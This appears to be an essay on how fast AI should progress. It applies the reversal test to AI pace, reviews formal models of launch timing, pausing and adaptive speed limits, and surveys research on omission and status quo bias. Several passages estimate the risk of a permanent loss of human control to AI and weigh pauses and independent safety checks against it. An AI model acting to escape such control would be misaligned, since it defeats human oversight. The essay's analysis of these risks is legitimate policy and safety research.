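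The best defence relies on Clarke's point about attempts that backfire. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warns that a badly implemented slowdown can make things worse, and Bostrom says the same of pauses. Attempts to speed AI up can backfire too. A person who fears both kinds of failure can oppose every current proposal without believing that a pace of tenfold a year is ideal. But their objection is then to the proposals, so they would have no reason to regret it if AI progress slowed by itself, for instance because research became harder.

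### What sets the stopping point?

Those who want slower progress because it keeps options open must also explain how much slower it should be. If slower is always better for keeping options open, half the current pace is better than the current pace, a tenth is better than half, and a complete halt is better still. Most of them don't want a permanent halt, so something other than keeping options open must determine the pace they prefer. This doesn't suggest that they are biased towards the status quo, since the pace they want isn't the present one.

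Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe Plan A as a slow decade that keeps the process reversible while the economy still roughly doubles every year. Alexander explains that the plan doesn't recommend going slower because the agreement between the United States and China would probably collapse if it had to last fifty years. Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow lasted decades before Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

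Alexander gives three more reasons. Even if inspectors found 98.5% of the world's AI chips, either country could use the hidden 1.5% to develop a dangerous system, and the AI Futures Project estimates that doing so would take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so work that needs a huge data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers, and inspectors could not find every group of computers that size. And the longer people wait for AI, the longer they face dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

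Under the plan, the two governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities during the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, at AI as able as the greatest human experts. The plan sets the pause at that level because waiting also closes options. The expert-level systems would then work on making more powerful ones safe. The authors say they would recommend a slower or faster schedule if their calculations required it, as one would expect of people not attached to a particular speed. Alexander adds that once trustworthy AI has reduced the dangers of waiting, it would be fine to wait until 2100.

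Amodei's call for a slowdown implies a different stopping point. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Under this rule, progress could continue as long as prevention kept improving, and could speed up if prevention got ahead. The rule could support today's pace only by coincidence, and Amodei thinks that pace is too fast.

How long a slowdown should last also depends on what people would do with the time. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter who preferred a much longer halt suggested raising human intelligence first, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. The commenter cited the reversal test to argue that a much more intelligent world would be better off. A co-author of the plan replied that enhancing most of the population was very unlikely even within 60 years. If that is right, a 25-year halt would end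 long before those wiser people could make the decision.

Supporters of a halt have other answers to the question of where to stop, most commonly that superintelligence cannot be undone while a pause can. If so, the case resembles that of the ancient forest, and option value favours caution. But this asymmetry is a reason to stop before the irreversible step, not to go slowly until then, so it is also consistent with Bostrom's proposal to hurry and then pause.

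People also disagree about which step is irreversible. Plan A allows AI as capable as top human experts if it stays in guarded data centres. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan believes that an efficient enough learning algorithm, once published, would make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Nobody can withdraw an idea that thousands of researchers have read, so on this view the irreversible step may come well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The commenter therefore wants restrictions on sharing research. Someone who relies on the asymmetry needs to say which step they think is irreversible and how close AI could safely come to it.

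A more specific argument for a freeze is that today's level of AI is at the limit of what people understand. The commenter who wants to restrict the sharing of research would also ban new models but would let widely deployed ones stay in use, since they probably won't cause a loss of human control. This does explain why a move in either direction could be bad. Withdrawing models with a good record would sacrifice their benefits for little extra safety, while new models would bring dangers that nobody has yet observed.

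But people know more about a model that millions have used for a year than about one that came out last week, and Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the aim is to stay within what people understand, the right level is probably somewhat below today's, and a consistent supporter might withdraw the newest models until more was known about them. The right level would also rise as people learned more, so the argument supports a limit that changes with the evidence, not a permanent freeze at one date's level.

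A halt may also be a natural point of agreement. Negotiators could argue endlessly over whether AI should improve threefold or fivefold a year, but zero stands out, and "no more powerful models" is an easier rule to state. This gives the status quo a legitimate advantage, like that of the side of the road everyone already drives on. A supporter of a halt can accept that another limit would be better in theory and still prefer the one countries can agree on.

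This advantage is smaller than it looks, because there isn't a single present level to agree on. Alexander says that China is behind the United States and would welcome an enforced tie. A freeze that held each country at its own level would keep China behind, while one that set the American level as a ceiling for everyone would let China catch up. Countries could also agree on limits other than the present level. Plan A uses the abilities of top human experts as a landmark and has both governments raise the ceiling at the same rate. Zero progress is a natural point of agreement only for people who want a halt, so it doesn't support the view that AI should keep improving tenfold a year.

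A slowdown could close options in several ways, although each has a possible remedy. A temporary limit may turn into a lasting ban. In 2011 Germany halted several nuclear power stations for what its government said would be three months, and most never reopened. Some temporary limits do end, as when scientists soon lifted the moratorium they had placed on some genetic research in 1974, and legislators can reduce the risk of a lasting ban by setting an expiry date. Companies may also accumulate computing power they cannot use until the limit ends, when capabilities would leap forward. Governments could control the supply of new chips and raise the ceiling in small steps, though a large unused stock would still tempt somebody to break the agreement. Finally, development may move to countries with looser rules. Plan A proposes tracing nearly all existing chips and moving them to data centres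 that both countries can inspect. That might work for an agreement between the main powers, but it would not help a country that slowed down alone.

### A thought experiment: the double reversal test in both directions

In the double reversal test, an intervention offsets an outside factor that later disappears. In the case of AI, that factor could either speed up progress or slow it down.

In one story, an earthquake damages the factories that make most AI chips. The number of doublings per year halves, so AI improves about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. Governments can subsidise new factories to restore the old pace. Would it be good to do so? Some years later, the damaged factories reopen while the new ones are still running, and the pace is about to rise to roughly 32-fold a year. Would it be good to close the new factories to prevent this?

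In the other story, researchers discover a much better training method. The number of doublings per year rises by half, so AI improves 32-fold a year. Governments can bring the pace back to tenfold by capping the computing power companies may use for training. Would the cap be good? Later the method stops producing gains, and with the cap still in force, AI improves only 3.2-fold a year. Would it be good to lift the cap?

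| | Factor, no intervention | Factor and intervention | Intervention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, offset by subsidies | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| Breakthrough, offset by a cap | 32-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |

(The cap has to be on computing power. A rule that nobody may improve AI more than tenfold a year would stop having any effect once the breakthrough was exhausted, so there would be nothing to reverse.)

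By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, someone who would subsidise the factories and later keep them open has a strong prima facie case for speeding AI up today. The case for slowing AI down is equally strong for someone who would impose the cap and later keep it. A consistent accelerationist accepts the subsidies and rejects the cap, while a consistent supporter of slowing does the opposite. Someone who thinks tenfold a year is best will approve both interventions and later reverse both, but then needs a reason for preferring that figure, just as existing clothes and doorways are a reason to keep people at their present height.

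The same person should hear both stories, because one alone could mislead. Suppose someone approves of the subsidies and would keep the factories, and also approves of the cap and would keep it. They now have a prima facie case for going faster and another for going slower, starting from the same pace, and the two cases can't both be right. Most likely, this person favours whichever policy is already in force, which is status quo bias about policy.

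The first half of the second story has already happened. If METR's estimate is correct, AI's contribution to research has raised Anthropic's pace of progress well above its historical level. Anyone who thought the earlier pace was best should now want something to offset the increase, or explain why the best pace has risen. Nobody expects AI to stop contributing to research, so nothing corresponds to the second half of the story, in which the outside factor disappears.

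A more fundamental problem with applying the test to a pace is that AI progress accumulates. When an outside factor that changed the pace disappears, the pace returns to what it was, but the capability level does not. In Bostrom and Ord's story, by contrast, the poison leaves the water and people's brains recover, so a society that had never taken the therapy would be back where it started.

Suppose the breakthrough lasts for one year and AI starts with a horizon of 27 hours. By the end of the year, the horizon reaches 270 hours with the cap and about 850 without it. If both worlds then return to improving tenfold a year, the capped world stays about six months behind. A one-year chip shortage slows progress instead, so without subsidies the horizon reaches only 85 hours, and that world stays six months behind the one that paid for new factories.

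This matters because people answer the two questions at different capability levels. They decide whether to impose the cap when the horizon is 27 hours, and whether to lift it when the horizon is 270 hours. Someone may reasonably think that tenfold a year was fine for the weaker systems but too fast for the stronger ones. They would impose the cap to keep the pace at tenfold and later refuse to lift it, but that doesn't mean a slower pace would have been better at the start. Similarly, someone may keep the subsidised factories because AI has become more useful in the meantime.

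The people in Bostrom and Ord's story had already taken the drawbacks and risks into account when they let intelligence rise. With AI, the drawbacks and risks at 270 hours may be quite different from those at 27 hours, so a judgement about one level may not apply to the other.

A shorter story would reduce the problem. At the current pace the horizon grows by only about 21% in a month, so if the shortage or the breakthrough began and ended within a month, the horizon would be nearly the same when people answered each question. But in that time they would have learned almost nothing about the subsidies or the cap. In the original story, people's second answer was informative partly because they had years of experience with the therapy.

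## Do models of AI timing put the best pace near the current one?

Someone who opposes both faster and slower AI progress could answer the reversal test with a model that weighs the benefits of AI against its dangers. If the best pace came out close to the present one, that would explain why a change in either direction makes things worse, without any status quo bias. Researchers published several models of this kind in 2026, including one by Bostrom, who had devised the test with Ord twenty years earlier.

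### How long should people alive today wait?

Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people who already exist, and for them waiting is dangerous too. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. If surgeons are getting better every year, the patient may be wise to wait, but might die before the operation.

In the simplest version, people launch superintelligence either now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if the probability of failure *x* satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people another 60 years instead of 1,400,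 the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, though, and then they have less reason to accept a high risk now. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research steadily lowers the probability of failure, and the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch, *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate *r* measures how fast safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* every year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

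The formula comes from comparing a launch now with a launch slightly later. Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Waiting raises the chance of success at a yearly rate of *rp*. But each person has a yearly chance *m*₀ of dying while waiting, and someone who dies loses a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *p*. Living through the wait offsets a small part of this loss, equal to *m*₁. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile when *rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), or when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The formula gives the time the risk takes to fall to that level.

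With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1400 and a risk that falls 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. An initial risk of 5% is already lower than that, so there is no reason to wait. From 20% it takes about 0.7 years to reach the threshold, and from 50% about 9.4 years. Other rates of safety progress give quite different delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
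|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When the initial risk is high, the best delay is longest if safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, people gain too little from waiting to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it improves very fast, a delay of a year or two is enough.

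The figure of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, but raising it would change little. If success made people immortal, the threshold at 10% a year would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if success gave people only 60 years, the threshold would fall to 6.4%, and people facing a 20% risk should wait nearly 11 years.

The answer also varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a delay of about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want one of nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

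### How close is the default to the best date?

A delay of zero doesn't support leaving things as they are, because people who face a risk of 5% should have launched well before now. The formula gives zero only because nobody can launch in the past. If the risk had been falling by 10% a year all along, the best time to launch would have been about 12 years ago.

For today to be within six months of the best date, the initial risk must be 17.7–19.6%. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the range moves to 14.4–16.0%. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, it moves again, to 23.5–26.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so someone who derives the default date from this model has to choose their assumptions quite precisely and should be able to justify them.

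Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom builds a second model with two phases. The first lasts until the system is ready, which takes 0, 5, 10 or 20 years by default. The second is a deliberate pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easier problems.

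A simplified example shows why the best pause is usually short. Suppose the risk is 20% on the day the system is ready, and falls at a yearly rate of 70% for four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. By the earlier formula, waiting is worthwhile at these rates only while the risk is above 2%, 7.8% and 32% respectively. The risk drops to about 13% after four months and to 10% a year later. Since 10% is below the 32% needed to justify waiting at the final rate, the best pause is 16 months.

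Bostrom then supposes that people can shorten the first phase too. In many of his scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than the default. In one, the system would be ready in five years by default, but the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. In other scenarios, the best launch date is later than the default. In several of these, people should still complete the first phase faster than the default pace, because they will learn more about safety in a month with the finished system than in a month without it.

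Bostrom assumes the default dates, and the best date is earlier or later than these depending on the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. None of this suggests that the default is a local optimum. He doesn't conclude that governments should speed AI up, and he thinks the first phase may be hard to change.

The pace that competition sets may not even be best for the companies themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Suppose each step forward has a 3% chance of causing the disaster. Suppose also that a step would raise a company's future profits by 5% if its rival stood still, but would leave both companies' profits unchanged if they advanced together. The two would do better to stop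 together, but each is tempted to take one more step.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends, but no earlier than a company without a serious rival would have stopped, and often later. If news of a stop travels slowly, both companies may keep going until the disaster happens. The pace therefore depends on how well rivals can observe and trust each other.

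### What changes if future people count?

Critics have mostly attacked Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this decision especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make philosophers care about the distant future. Haggstrom adds that the model measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects that most people would find it outrageous to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

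Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom considers this too convenient, since Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first and policymakers may take it as advice. The demand for consent counts against rushing, but it doesn't favour the present pace, since most people never agreed to that either.

Online commenters have also pointed out that many people alive today care about their descendants and humanity's survival, so they want more than to lengthen their own lives. In the model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls 10% a year, existing people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 18.6%. With an initial risk of 5%, they could wait about five years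 instead of launching immediately.

Some commenters also complain that the main calculations leave out the progress against ageing that could happen without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this as a variation and agrees it would justify longer waits. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, people facing a 20% risk that falls 10% a year should wait 6.6 years instead of 0.7.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how much depends on whose interests count, because it includes everyone who might ever live. Delay is still a loss, since each year humanity fails to use resources that could support an enormous number of good lives. But if the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses only a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

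People should not actually wait that long if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which the best time to launch depends on the balance between this background risk and the progress of safety research. Let *s* be the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes, and suppose a successful launch would end these dangers. To give humanity the best chance of survival, people should wait until *rp* = *s*(1 − *p*). With the risk from AI falling 10% a year, the delays are:

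| What people risk by waiting | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own deaths (2.5% a year) | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Extinction from other causes (1% a year) | None | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Extinction from other causes (0.1% a year) | 15.9 years | 29 years | 37.7 years |

The first row is Bostrom's calculation for existing people. The last row has the same AI risk and the same safety research, but the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a delay of 16 years. The best timing doesn't depend on the ethical view alone. Someone who counts future people and thinks the risk from other dangers is as high as 1% a year would still launch at once if the risk from AI is 5%.

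Ord, Bostrom's co-author on the reversal test, raises a different problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). A common argument for speeding up progress is that everyone afterwards enjoys a better world sooner. Ord argues that the benefit depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner. Suppose a year of human history is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 by the end, and people jump ahead by a year. If an outside event fixes the end date, they skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 10. If technology causes the end, so that it also comes a year earlier, they lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing.

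AI could speed up both good discoveries and dangerous ones, so Ord's argument makes the benefit of faster progress very uncertain. It doesn't show that today's pace is best, because if bringing everything forward is harmful, delaying everything would be an improvement. He suggests thinking less about the overall speed of progress and more about which kinds should come first. For AI, safety research is an obvious candidate.

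### When is a pause worth most?

In Bostrom's models, all the danger from AI comes at the launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads it over the months in which AI becomes more capable. This period starts when an AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed it lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which Gan adopts, and many other forecasters put the danger far lower.

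Part of the danger comes from using AI at a given level of capability, and it grows with the time spent at that level. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it is the same whether the advance is fast or slow. A slower pace by itself therefore increases the total danger, because it prolongs exposure to each system without making the advances any safer. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer.

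Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a quantity *H* that corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing for a month is

value = *mA* − *w*,

where *m* is how much safety knowledge a month of research adds, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of running the current AI for another month. At the start, *m* = 0.086, *A* = 1.386 and *w* = 0.002, so a month of pause saves about 0.117. One such month lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

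A pause helps less the later it starts. The AI in use becomes more dangerous, which makes waiting riskier, and new knowledge can reduce only the danger that remains ahead, which shrinks over time. By month 15.9, a pause makes catastrophe more likely.

These results assume that safety research keeps its usual share of computing power during the pause, that every month of it is equally productive, and that what researchers learn from weaker systems protects people just as well against stronger ones. They also assume that the company then resumes the same development at the same speed, and that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete. The figure of 0.117 is not evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the value of *m* by judgement. He set it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, to match the AI Futures Project's estimate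 for a system of independent safety checks.

Slowing AI development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. One policy Gan examines reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the policy raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A later pause is better under other assumptions. Gan also considers a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power from developing AI to making it safer. If safety research stays equally productive and its findings remain useful, the best time to pause is the very start, which cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15%. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps by then, the best time to pause is month 9.2.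 Pausing then leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Bostrom would have people hurry first and pause later, while the reverse order is better in Gan's main scenario. Each order follows from assumptions about when safety research is most useful and when the danger arises. A constant pace is not best in either model. Under Gan's most thorough policy, the company devotes a year to safety and then repeats the original development at its original speed. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can match the earlier speed with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 2%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

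The two models also use very different rates for how quickly safety research reduces risk. In Gan's scenario, a month of research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger, or about 64% a year. Putting this rate into Bostrom's formula for existing people allows only a rough comparison, because the models define risk differently. The best delay becomes nine months if the initial risk is 5%, 2.1 years if it is 20% and 3 years if it is 50%. At 10% a year, the best delays were zero, 0.7 years and 9.4 years. So people who agree that only existing lives count can still disagree about whether to wait at all, because they have different views on how quickly research makes AI safer. As Gan notes, nobody has measured this.

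### A limit that changes with the evidence

If nobody knows the numbers that determine the best pace, a government might set a limit now and change it as it learns more. People learn some things about a technology by waiting and others only by trying it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. Learning by doing is risky because society cannot return to a lower level of technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

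In the model, a company decides how far to take a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and a regulator decides what to allow. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also be too willing to take risks, because it gains more than its share of the benefits or suffers less than its share of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a cap on how far the company can take the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap when new information arrives.

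Suppose another step forward gains society 10 if the technology is safe and loses it 30 if it is dangerous. The company receives all of the gain but bears only a third of the harm. When the probability of danger is 20%, the step is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to society, so the regulator allows it. Then new evidence raises the probability to 40%. The step is now worth 6 − 12 = −6 to society but still 6 − 4 = 2 to the company. The company goes ahead if the regulator set a fixed limit at the beginning, but has to stop under an adaptive cap. If the evidence had been reassuring, the regulator could have raised the cap and let the technology advance faster than it first planned.

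Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive cap is robust, meaning that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know and every degree of recklessness they consider. In the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can do no better than impose its own choice. A company that knows more might choose to go slower than the cap. Because it is at least as willing to take risks as society, anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too. So the regulator has no reason to require a minimum pace.

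They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only robust policy that the regulator will still want to follow later. They don't analyse a permanently fixed pace separately, but the example shows that a regulator who has promised one will want to break the promise as soon as the evidence changes. A fixed pace can be best only if nothing people learn would change the right decision, and someone who believes that cannot also defend the pace as a way of waiting for better information.

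The theory leaves open where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because further development taught people a lot and did no significant harm. They add that AI may still be some way from needing any policy action. On that view, the right cap could now be above companies' current pace, and could fall below it as soon as worrying evidence appeared.

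## Could omission bias explain the preference instead?

Models of AI timing give no reason to think that today's pace is the best one. People may still want to leave it alone because they are attached to it, or because of omission bias, which makes harm from inaction seem less bad than harm from action.

The two biases are easy to confuse because doing nothing usually preserves the status quo. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote that omission bias may account for some findings that psychologists had attributed to status quo bias. The difference matters for AI because a government that does nothing will still see a great deal of change.

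### Experiments that separate the two biases

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, invented cases in which a person has to act to keep things as they are. Frank's investment manager asks whether he would object to moving his shares to another company. Frank doesn't object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept them. Henry's manager asks him the same thing, but Henry objects, keeps his shares, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had let the manager switch them. So Frank's situation changes although he does nothing, while Henry has to act to preserve his. Two other investors make the same losing choices without anybody asking them. Paul keeps his shares by doing nothing, and George switches his.

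Twenty people ranked the four investors by how bad they would feel, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the least bad. The average ranks were:

| | Kept the same shares | Changed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 3.35 (Paul) | 2.20 (Frank) |
| Acted | 1.40 (Henry) | 2.05 (George) |

People expected Henry to feel worse than Frank, which is the opposite of what they should expect if change itself caused the regret. Ritov and Baron used five stories of this kind, including one about a plane crash and one about a lost job. Fourteen of the 20 people usually expected the person in Henry's position to feel worse, and four usually expected the opposite.

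Expected regret is not the same as a choice, so Ritov and Baron ran a second experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of options, such as two insurance policies, each better than the other in one respect. The participants first adjusted one of the figures in each pair until the two options seemed equally good. A computer then showed them the same pairs repeatedly, varying which option was the current one and which would result if they did nothing.

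When two versions differed only in what would result from doing nothing, 72% of the choices that changed favoured inaction. When they differed only in the status quo, 51% favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance. The effect of inaction was real but modest. Out of 100 comparisons, roughly 18 choices changed in favour of inaction, 7 changed in favour of action and 75 stayed the same.

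In a third experiment, participants again filled in a figure that would make two options equally good. Telling them that one option was the status quo did not change the figures they gave. Filling in a number involves no choice between acting and not acting, so omission bias could not affect their answers.

In the second experiment, some status quo bias remained when both options required an action, with 62% of the choices that changed favouring the status quo. In a 1994 study, Maurice Schweitzer found stronger evidence that omission bias and status quo bias are separate. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), he found omission bias when neither option was the status quo, and status quo bias when neither option was an omission. Baron and Ritov's own experiments also found a preference for the status quo that did not depend on omission bias. Both biases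 therefore seem to exist, and the classic studies of portfolios and health plans measured them together.

### Vaccination, and whether the effect is real

The best-known experiments on omission bias concern vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 people to imagine having a one-year-old child during a flu epidemic. Without a vaccine, the child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. The vaccine always prevented flu, but its side effects killed some children. Participants were asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still use it.

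A parent who wants only to keep the child alive should accept a vaccine that kills up to 9 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from flu. People gave similar answers, about 5.8 on average, when asked about supporting a law requiring vaccination. They accepted more deaths, about 7 in 10,000, when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent flu, so a death apparently mattered less to them when the flu caused it.

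A variation on this experiment bears directly on keeping options open. Ritov and Baron told people that only 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, and that no test could show which ones. The child's overall risk was the same as before, but the average limit fell to about 4.4. Twelve of the 20 people became less willing to vaccinate, and two became more willing. Perhaps they suspected that a parent could get such a test somehow. Ritov and Baron therefore told another 22 people that doctors could do the test only at birth and that it had not existed when their child was born. Eight of them became less willing to vaccinate, and one became more willing.

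Ritov and Baron suggest that people who notice a gap in their information want to fill it before they act, even if filling it is impossible. Someone who says we don't yet know enough about AI to act may expect to learn something useful, as option value requires, or may feel the same reluctance as these imaginary parents.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, dispute the whole finding. A clear majority of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults they surveyed chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. They argue that the earlier method of measuring people's limits could make a majority look opposed to vaccines when it wasn't. In their data, people mostly tried to avoid regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choice.

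Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their participants showed no omission bias, but that the substantial minority who did could still lower vaccination rates or influence policy. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004), their reply to the critics, reported new data that showed the bias with what they considered appropriate methods. They also found that some people have the opposite bias, towards action. They revised their explanation to say that the bias depends mainly on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, rather than on whether the person acts.

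*When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a survey of parents, found that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, partly because they expected to feel more to blame for side effects. Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, surveyed 748 people in Britain and found that the number of reported side effects influenced them more for vaccines than for treatments with identical risks. Omission bias doesn't explain this difference, because taking a treatment is as much an action as having a vaccine. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's general attitudes to vaccination and their anxiety about illness.

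The evidence is firmer for moral judgements. In a story Spranca, Minsk and Baron used in 1991, a tennis player, John, knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing at their club. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and nobody thought his silence was worse.

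Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each of them read only one ending of a story, so they could not compare the two. People who read that someone caused the harm by acting still judged the behaviour more immoral than those who read the inaction ending, by a little under half a standard deviation. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication. But people expected more regret after inaction than after action, the reverse of what Ritov and Baron had found with Frank and Henry, so regret may not drive the moral judgements.

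*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 21 samples from 13 articles. The average omission bias was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), which means that a typical judgement of a harmful act is harsher than about 67% of judgements of an equally harmful omission. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. People will therefore probably blame a government more for harm its AI policies cause than for harm it fails to prevent. It is less certain that they would choose a worse policy to avoid acting.

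### What each bias predicts about AI

Omission bias and attachment to today's capability level lead to different conclusions about AI, depending on who is deciding:

| Decision | Doing nothing means | Omission bias favours | Attachment to today's capability level favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government considers limiting AI development | Companies continue | Letting progress run | A halt |
| A company considers building a more powerful model | The company's systems stay as they are | Not building it | Not building it |
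| A government considers renewing a freeze that is about to expire | Progress resumes | Letting the freeze expire | Renewing it |
| A government considers lifting a freeze with no end date | The freeze continues | Keeping the freeze | Keeping the freeze |

In the last two rows, the wording of a law determines which policy omission bias favors. Ritov and Baron mention one remedy for people's reluctance to act, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, but they think such laws may go too far against the status quo. They suggest requiring a decision either way, so that neither outcome happens by default.

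If people regard the present trend as the status quo, status quo bias and omission bias again favour the same choice in the first row, because a government that does nothing lets the trend continue. If progress then speeds up by itself, someone attached to the old pace would want a limit to restore it, while omission bias would still favour doing nothing.

What counts as doing nothing is not always obvious. People at a company that trains a new model every few months may feel that stopping is the real decision. Prentice and Koehler suggested that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. Baron and Ritov found a small preference of this kind, but it could not account for omission bias. At a company that normally builds models, such a preference would favour building the next one, while omission bias would count against it.

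Officials may also lean towards action. Ritov and Baron report that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite of omission bias. A minister who expects to be blamed for any AI disaster might support restrictions that do more harm than good.

Each bias can explain some versions of the wish to keep options open but not others. Omission bias easily explains the view that it is too early to regulate AI because nobody knows enough yet. Attachment to today's capability level does not explain that view, since unregulated companies will soon exceed that level. Either bias could explain the view that a company should not build superintelligence until people understand it better.

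Omission bias less plausibly explains demands for a worldwide halt, because a halt requires action, including laws, inspectors and treaties. Stopping might still feel like an omission to someone who thinks of humanity as one person deciding whether to build a dangerous machine. But attachment to the present is the simpler explanation, if bias is involved at all. Neither bias explains support for a limit that rises and falls with the evidence, because such a limit requires repeated action and doesn't preserve any particular state of affairs.

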